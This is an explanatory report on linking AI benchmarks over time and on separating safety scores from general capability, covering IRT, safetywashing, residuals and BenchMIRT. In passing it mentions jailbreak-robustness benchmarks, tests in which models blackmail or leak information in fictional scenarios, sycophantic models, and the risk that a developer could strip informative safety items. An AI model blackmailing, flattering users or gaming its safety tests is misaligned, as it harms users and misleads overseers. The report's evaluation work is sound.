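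A model trained to refuse the leaked prompts is safer on those prompts, but linking the tests would count this as a general improvement. Other changes can cause the opposite error. For example, a stricter judge makes the anchors look harder, so the linked scores understate progress.

### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Researchers can link two tests that have no items in common if some of the same models have taken both. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, used this approach to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge and similar skills, but none of them tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

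The equation has the same form as the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

A small example shows how the chain works. Both benchmarks have a slope of 2, and the older one has a difficulty of 0.

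| | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 12% | 1 |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% | 2 |

B scores 88% on the older benchmark, which puts it one unit above A. B scores 12% on the newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above B's capability. C scores 50% on the newer benchmark, so its capability equals that difficulty and is two units above A's, although A and C have never taken the same test.

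This chain is weak because it depends on one model. If B had scored 27% on the newer benchmark, perhaps because of a better prompt, C's estimated capability would have been 1.5. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. That left 179 models and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

This method also needs a zero point. The researchers gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A single fit then estimates everything else, so there are no separate calibrations to connect. However, new results can shift the estimates for every model and benchmark.

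### Checks on the common scale

Ho and colleagues varied many of their choices. The estimates changed little when they used other benchmarks to fix the zero point. Requiring less overlap gave similar results, but more models had capability estimates that looked oddly high or low. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve.

They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a result, and once from recent benchmarks on which none had. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units on average, or roughly two and a half months of progress at the rate they found. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so this is weak evidence of tuning. The check would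 also miss leaks that affected both groups of benchmarks equally.

A comparison with outside data was more encouraging. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human would need. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts this length from a model's capability, using about 60% of the models with both measurements. On the other models, the formula explained 85% of the variation in task length on a logarithmic scale.

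Capability is not a single quantity. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects which company appears to be ahead. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence, because the method uses only average scores.

A new benchmark is probably too hard at first. When almost every model scores near zero, the scores fall on the flat part of the curve relating ability to score, so they give little information about how far the benchmark's difficulty is above the models' ability.

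### The pace of capability

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This yearly gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, it would raise a score from 50% to 63%. Repeating the estimate 100 times, each time without a random set of benchmarks, gave a median rate of 0.54 units a year.

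The main estimate uses data from 2023 onwards. When Ho and colleagues added the sparser results from earlier years, the estimated rate fell to 0.42 units a year, so the starting date affected the result more than the choice of benchmarks did.

They also found a possible acceleration. In the best fit with one change of pace, capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 falls just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The result would be weak evidence by itself, but METR's measurements had also suggested faster progress from 2024.

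Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has different units, and updates the index with new results. Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024)* page lists that model at 116 and the highest-scoring model at 169. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index to watch for faster progress. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 155.5 using only 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. Anthropic compared that score with scores for Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Claude Mythos Preview (158.3) on the same 11 evaluations, so the smaller set can't by itself create a gap between models.

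### No comparable scale for safety

One search of research preprints found no safety scale linked across years, though one may exist. The closest match was the eight-benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which could serve as the first year of a linked scale. They found that three fixed tests of 25 items each were enough to recover the study's three factors, so a developer could repeat those 75 items every year as a short set of anchors. But the items come from published benchmarks, so they could leak or may have leaked already.

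The method of Ho and colleagues would be harder to apply to safety. It requires scores from many models on the same tests, but much safety testing uses private prompts. HELM Safety does test many models on the same items, but it is mostly saturated.

Saturation would also make the scale very sensitive to small errors, as it does with item response theory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had harmless response rates of 99.38% and 99.63% on Anthropic's test in February 2026. With a slope of 1, this difference of 0.25 percentage points becomes about half a unit of ability. That is close to a year's progress on the capability scale, although the two scales' units aren't equivalent. A judge that misclassified one response in 400 could produce the whole difference.

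A safety scale would also need separate dimensions for responses to harmful requests and for over-refusal. Ho and colleagues' single number works fairly well for capability because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

Anchors and shared models both require old and new tests to overlap. Truong and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by predicting a question's difficulty from its wording. They used 22 datasets with 217,268 questions and results from 172 models. The open model Llama 3 8B turned each question and a short description of its dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear formula then converted the list into a difficulty, with weights chosen to best explain which models had answered which questions correctly.

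The predicted difficulties explained the models' responses on data left out of the fit about as well as difficulties estimated directly from responses did. A test-maker could therefore estimate the difficulty of a new question before any model had answered it.

Truong and colleagues tested separately whether ability estimates stay stable when a test gets easier or harder. From each dataset, they drew 50 easy and 50 hard sets of 100 questions and used them to score a model left out of the calibration. The ability estimates from item response theory matched the model's result on the full dataset, while the average scores were often far off. This experiment used difficulties estimated from responses, so it supports adjusting for difficulty in general more than predicting difficulty from text.

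Another of their comparisons is less informative than it looks, because one of the two methods could not have done better than guessing. They used a model's results on 50 questions to predict which of 50 others it would pass. Item response theory scored 0.78 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5. Predicting from the model's average score got 0.5, because that method gives every question the same chance of being passed and so can't rank them.

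They also trained a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty, including new ones for the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. For eight models left out of the calibration, abilities measured on the original and the generated questions correlated at 0.81. This is promising for a test that needs regular replacement, although eight models is a very small sample.

The formula is based on past models, which limits its use over several years. If a developer fixes one weakness, prompts that exploit it become easier for new models, but their wording and predicted difficulty stay the same. The narrow fix would then look like a general improvement in the estimate, as happens with leaked anchors.

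### The safety of GPT-3.5 over time

Truong and colleagues used AIR-Bench to compare four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They reported that its safety improved between January and June 2023, then declined with the November update. They date version 0125 to January 2023, but OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced that version on 25 January 2024. Epoch AI gives the same date as OpenAI.

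The table puts the versions in the right order. The last column gives the chance of a safe response to an item of difficulty 0.

| Version | Date | Ability | Chance of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | March 2023 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 0613 | June 2023 | 0.99 | 73% |
| 1106 | November 2023 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0125 | January 2024 | −0.63 | 35% |

The large improvement in early 2023 disappears, leaving a small rise followed by a fall across two releases. Truong and colleagues give no margins of error for these values, but 400 questions of suitable difficulty would give a standard error of about 0.1, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 1.6 units. All four versions were tested on the same benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method can link different benchmarks.

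### Rating difficulty with fixed rubrics

Truong and colleagues' difficulty values still depend on which models supplied the responses. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines difficulty without using any model's results. Its 18 rubrics each cover a different demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each level.

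A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks to produce a set called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". One item might ask where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It could get level 4 for understanding other people's minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items whose demands on the other scales are no higher. The 18 abilities form a profile, which researchers can compare with the demands of a new question. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4.

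Adding a stronger model to the study doesn't change the other models' scores, because the scale doesn't depend on the average model. In principle, researchers could compare a test from 2024 with one from 2026 without any shared items or models, as long as they rated both tests with the same rubrics.

Two of the scales, Volume and Atypicality, cover features that can change a score without changing the skill a test is meant to measure. A question that asks for ten simple additions and gives credit only if all ten are right has more volume than a single addition and is harder, but it needs no better arithmetic. Atypicality rates how unusual an item is, which matters because a model may have memorised a familiar one. Neither rating can show whether a particular item has leaked.

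Zhou and colleagues found that the ratings predicted success on individual items better than methods based on text embeddings or fine-tuning, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The scales have no upper limit, but the first version of the test doesn't distinguish levels above 5, so its estimates for the strongest models are less reliable. The ratings could also drift if a different language model applied the rubrics. Test-makers could check for this by having the new rater rescore some of the old items.

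The 18 scales measure the demands on a model's knowledge and abilities, not its willingness to refuse. Zhou and colleagues mention traits that affect safety only as a possible extension. A safety rubric might rate how well a request hides its purpose, but it would work only if such features predicted models' behaviour. They might not, since a model may comply even when the purpose is obvious because its developer never trained it to refuse that kind of request.

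### Older models on a revised test

Developers can link two versions of their own tests by running older models again, if those models haven't changed. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports results on a newer set of challenging conversations. It warns that the scores for earlier models come from their latest versions, so they may differ from the scores it published at launch. A reader who compared the new scores with the launch scores couldn't separate changes in the models from any changes in the test.

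Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 give a clearer example. In February, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 99.38% for Sonnet 4.6. The Sonnet 5 card lists Sonnet 4.6 again, with results from an updated version of the test. The later figures in this table are for models without a system prompt.

| | Sonnet 4.6, February card | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 card | Sonnet 5 |
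|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 99.38% | 97.71% | 96.65% |
| Refusals of benign requests | 0.41% | 0.40% | 0.59% |

If each model's score is taken from its own card, the harmless response rate falls by 2.7 points. The repeated result for Sonnet 4.6 shows that about 1.7 points of this came from changes in the testing and about 1.1 from the new model. The number of policy areas rose from 15 to 16, but Anthropic otherwise describes the changes only as routine updates. The benign requests seem to have stayed about equally difficult, so the rise in refusals comes from the model.

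Anthropic attributes the remaining 1.1 points mainly to conversations about illegal drugs, where harm-reduction advice sometimes included specific doses. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service, scoring 99.20% against 98.29%.

Sonnet 4.6 can also link Opus 4.6 (99.64% in February) to Opus 5 (96.34% in July), whose published tables have no model in common. Sonnet 4.6 failed about 3.7 times as often on the updated test. If the same were true of Opus 4.6, it would have scored about 98.7%, and the update would explain only 1 point of the 3.3-point fall. If the update instead lowered Opus 4.6's score by as many points as Sonnet 4.6's, it would explain 1.7 points. Either way, Opus 5 would be less safe than Opus 4.6 on this test. Both estimates rely on a single shared model and assume that Opus 5 was given the same version of the test as Sonnet 5.

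Anthropic made a larger change to its tests of longer conversations about tracking and surveillance. It ran older models on the revised set and warned that their scores might not match those in earlier cards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have no score on the new version because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US government export control directive. Their earlier results can be compared with results on the new version only through models tested on both.

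## Separating safety from general capability

Even if linking works perfectly and the difficulty of a safety test stays constant, a new model may score higher than an old one for reasons unrelated to safety work. A model with broader knowledge and better reading comprehension will repeat fewer misconceptions, just as it will pass more exams, so a developer can raise scores on a truthfulness test just by training a larger model.

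*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to check whether safety benchmarks track general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to general capability.

### The capability correlation

Ren and colleagues ran 26 open chat models on 12 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They turned the results into one capability score per model:

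1. Rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the models' mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the 12 rescaled scores that varies most between models, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
3. Use each model's weighted sum as its capability score.

With three equally weighted benchmarks, each weight would be 0.58. A model that scored 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations above average on them would get 0.58 × 3.0, or about 1.7. In the study, this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. Scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

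The researchers then scored the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the capability scores. This capability correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, around 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

They call any correlation below 40% low, including negative ones, though this cutoff is a convention. As examples of high correlations, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

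With only 26 models, a benchmark can easily fall on the wrong side of that threshold by chance. If the models were independent, a benchmark with a true correlation of 60% would have a measured correlation below 40% in about one study in ten. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models belong to the same few families.

### Results for different kinds of safety test

| Property | Benchmark or measure | Correlation |
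|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Jailbreak robustness | GCG | −28.4% |
| | Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| | TAP, an automated attack | −42.8% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Questions written by a model | −66.8% |
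| Lack of hazardous knowledge | WMDP (biology, chemistry, cyber) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between two answers, and MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversations, with grades meant to match human preferences. People prefer correct and well-written answers, so capable models do well on both. Ren and colleagues conclude that such "alignment" scores are hard to tell apart from capability scores. Measures of alignment that don't test human preference may not have this weakness.

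The result for truthfulness depends on the scoring rule. On the free-form version of TruthfulQA, the correlation was 32.8% when the judge considered only whether answers were true, and 72.9% when the score also included how informative they were. The same questions can therefore fall below or above the 40% threshold.

Negative correlations have several causes. WMDP tests knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers and counts wrong answers as safe, so more knowledgeable models are bound to score worse. On the sycophancy test, more capable chat models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to want.

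A weak model may look safe against jailbreaks because it can't carry out the request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a benchmark may rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could never have helped to design a weapon. This could explain why the correlation for human-written jailbreaks was −79.2% among base models (models without chatbot training) and only −31.4% among chat models. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, so these models' scores can also differ for a reason that has little to do with capability.

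### Two measures of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. For this property, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on the same questions as the measure of capability. The two scores in the table give opposite verdicts because one of them contains accuracy. Their breakdown of the Brier score, for the answer a model chooses, is:

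Brier score = squared calibration error + average of p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that are right at each level of confidence. If one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. The RMS calibration error leaves out the last term, so it is 0 for both models.

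Ren and colleagues recommend building safety measures like this one, which remove capability by design. They doubt that researchers will keep using scores that are adjusted afterwards. Hendrycks and Dietterich offered an adjusted measure of robustness to image corruptions in 2019, but according to Ren and colleagues, later researchers went back to measures that follow capability more closely. Most safety tests, however, have no formula that separates out capability so neatly, and for those, adjusting the scores may be the only choice.

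### One model's distance from the line

The capability correlation is a judgement about a benchmark. To judge a model, researchers can fit a trend line as they do for effective robustness, with general capability in place of standard accuracy:

capability residual = safety score − score that the line predicts from capability

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, published figures for 18 models that are enough for a worked example. R-Judge is a test in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the safe records and on the unsafe ones. The capability measure here is the model provider's reported score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The least-squares line through the 18 models is:

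predicted balanced accuracy = 0.477 + 0.00436 × GPQA score

Amazon's Nova-Lite scored 42.0 on GPQA, so the line predicts 0.477 + 0.183 = 0.66. It actually scored 0.79, and its residual is 0.13.

| Model | GPQA | R-Judge | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-Lite | 42.0 | 0.79 | 0.66 | +0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3 | 0.78 | 0.77 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7 | 0.55 | 0.68 | −0.13 |
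| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.0 | 0.78 | 0.76 | +0.02 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores as expected for its capability. Nova-Lite has nearly the same raw score, but that is much better than expected for its capability. Anyone assessing a new model this way should leave it out of the fit, because including it pulls the line towards its score. When the line is fitted without Nova-Lite, it predicts 0.65 for Nova-Lite, and the residual rises to 0.14.

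The last two rows compare small OpenAI models from successive generations. The raw score rose by 5 points, but the gain in GPQA alone predicts a rise of 11, so the residual fell from 0.08 to 0.02. The fall could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.04. Either way, the raw gain is not evidence that the newer model recognises danger better than its general ability would suggest.

A benchmark can track capability across models in general and still separate two models of similar capability. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge's balanced accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA under their own test conditions. By the 40% rule, R-Judge is prone to safetywashing. Yet the R-Judge residuals of Nova-Lite and Llama 3.1 70B differ by 26 points, although their GPQA scores differ by less than 5 points.

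### Do residuals reflect anything real?

A residual contains everything that the line leaves out, including measurement error. One check is whether residuals on two related tests agree. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which measures how far an AI agent gets with harmful tasks, with a test of forbidden requests under three jailbreaks. After adjusting both for capability, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This suggests that the residuals capture more than noise, but it doesn't show that they capture safety in general, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

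A model's safety ranking also seems to depend on its developer. Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety rankings of a larger group of models for capability, then measured how much of the remaining variation the developer explained. On a scale where 1 means the developer explains all of it, the result for seven organisations with at least three models each was 0.57 for jailbreaks and 0.34 for a test of whether models blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. Differences in safety training could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between companies.

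### When a correlated property still matters

Truthfulness is no less important when scores on it correlate highly with general capability. False medical advice harms the person who acts on it whether the error came from missing knowledge or bad training, so a hospital choosing a chatbot should look at the raw truthfulness score.

Ren and colleagues would accept much of this. Their argument is about credit and priorities. If a property improves whenever developers build more capable models, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that persist. The companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adds that the analysis covers benchmarks that researchers try to optimise, not diagnostic tests of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

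Using the residual as a safety rating would be a mistake, most clearly when the line slopes downwards. Suppose scores for avoiding sycophancy fall by 5 points per unit of capability, and a new model is two units more capable than the last one but gets the same score. Its residual is 10 points higher, which may be a real achievement by its developer, but it still agrees with users' mistakes as often as the last one did.

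The adjustment can also remove too much. Companies with the money to train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. The line would then include the results of that spending in the effect of capability, and a careful developer would get no credit for safety work that is typical for models of similar capability.

Comparing models from the same organisation helps to separate safety from general capability. Wang and colleagues did this for six organisations with at least four models each, and found that the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It averaged −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. These averages are rough because there are so few models per organisation, but they give little sign of a strong, general effect in either direction.

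*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison across ten languages and ten leading models. Across combinations of model and language, higher scores on general knowledge questions went with lower attack success rates, with a correlation of −0.47. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average brought the correlation to −0.03. Models that scored higher on general knowledge in a language than these averages predicted did not tend to resist more attacks in it.

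### When a low correlation is only noise

A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a capability correlation near 0%, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show whether a benchmark is good. Random error also lowers the measured correlation. If a test's true correlation with capability is 80%, but only a quarter of the variance in its scores comes from real differences between models, the measured correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.25, or 40%.

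Small samples can also overstate a correlation. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge's specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.85 in their first nine models but 0.16 with 20 models. Specificity would therefore have looked like a measure of capability in the smaller sample, even though it was nearly independent of capability in the larger one.

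The correlation also ignores how much scores change. If safety scores rose from 50.0% to 50.5% in perfect step with capability, the correlation would be 100%, but nobody could present that half-point as a breakthrough. Ren and colleagues therefore consider a benchmark most open to misuse when its scores both correlate strongly with capability and rise steeply with it.

### Whether the line has moved

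All the models in the 2024 study are now old, and the relationship between capability and safety can change with training methods. The companion post says that truthfulness seemed less tied to scale among weaker models than it later became, and predicts the same change for sycophancy.

Wang and colleagues saw a possible change in how capability relates to safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Among their original 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Among 19 models they added later, the correlation was 0.07. However, the difference between the correlation for the original group and the correlation for all the models together could be due to chance, and the later models were not simply a newer generation.

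In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) check this more broadly, with 53 models and 48 benchmarks. They report that their findings hold separately for models released before and after October 2024. Tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour, which include WMDP and sycophancy, still had strong negative correlations with capability. Safety tests with the same stated subject often agreed poorly with each other. This supports the general pattern beyond the models of 2024, but the study compared rankings, which can stay the same while the line relating safety to capability shifts up or down.

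A measure of progress should detect such a shift, but refitting the line every year would hide it. The average residual of the models used in a least-squares fit is always zero, so each year's models would look average by that year's standard. Keeping an old line fixed avoids this, but it means making predictions outside the range of the original data. The R-Judge line comes from models with GPQA scores between 28 and 77, and nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear for a model that scores 95.

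### Separating the items within a benchmark

The capability correlation treats a benchmark as a unit, but one benchmark can contain several kinds of item. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies item response theory with more than one ability to results from 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, with over 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks measure reasoning and ten measure safety. In the usual form of such a model, the probability that a model passes an item is:

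P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

The two θs are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ show how much the item depends on each ability, and a higher d means a harder item. Ai2, a research nonprofit, did not specify which benchmarks belonged together. Two main abilities emerged each time Ai2 ran the analysis, and it identified them as safety and general reasoning.

The table shows how strongly some of the benchmarks correlate with each ability. The direction of an estimated ability is arbitrary, so the last column gives only the size of the correlation.

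| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety (size only) |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Several studies link BBQ scores to general capability. BBQ asks questions about people in everyday situations, and a model can get them wrong through prejudice or by losing track of who did what. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy follows reasoning tests more closely than other tests of bias. In the 2024 study, the part of BBQ that gives enough information to answer had a capability correlation of 76.8%, while the ambiguous part had a correlation of −37.3%.

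That split was visible because BBQ already came in two parts. BenchMIRT can find divisions from responses to individual items. In WildJailbreak, 2,000 of the 2,250 prompts are harmful and track safety. The other 250 are harmless prompts that test for over-refusal, and they lean towards general reasoning. HarmBench's copyright items, which also stood out in the study by Stewart and colleagues, are much less related to safety than the rest of that test.

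A simplified example shows why this matters for a trend. Suppose harmful items depend only on safety and harmless ones only on reasoning, with a₂ = 1 and d = −1. If a new model is no safer than its predecessor but its reasoning ability rises from 0 to 1, the pass rate rises from 73% to 88% on the harmless items and stays the same on the harmful ones. With WildJailbreak's mix of harmful and harmless items, the overall score rises by 1.7 points. If a later edition had equal numbers of both, the same change would raise the score by 7.5 points.

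The correlation for the whole of WildJailbreak does not show this, because harmless prompts make up only a ninth of the test. BenchMIRT also adds to the work of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who derived their three safety factors from safety tests alone. It analyzes reasoning tests together with safety tests, so researchers can see which safety items behave like reasoning tests.

Scores labelled "safety" may still reflect other things, such as answer format. Desai and colleagues found that, across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. HarmBench and WildJailbreak use free-form answers, while BBQ and WMDP are multiple choice, so part of the divide between safety and reasoning could come from format. Format can't easily explain the split within WildJailbreak, where both kinds of prompt require free-form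 answers.

The finding about harmless prompts may not apply to other tests of over-refusal. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench resembled other over-refusal tests much more than tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. WildJailbreak's 250 harmless prompts may require more careful reading.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, compared with 70% for a method that assumed each model would do as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. However, the plain average score was slightly better for ranking models on unseen items. BenchMIRT's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results for which the standard methods were designed.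 Ai2 also warns that publishing estimates for each item could let a developer remove the most informative safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model would pass.
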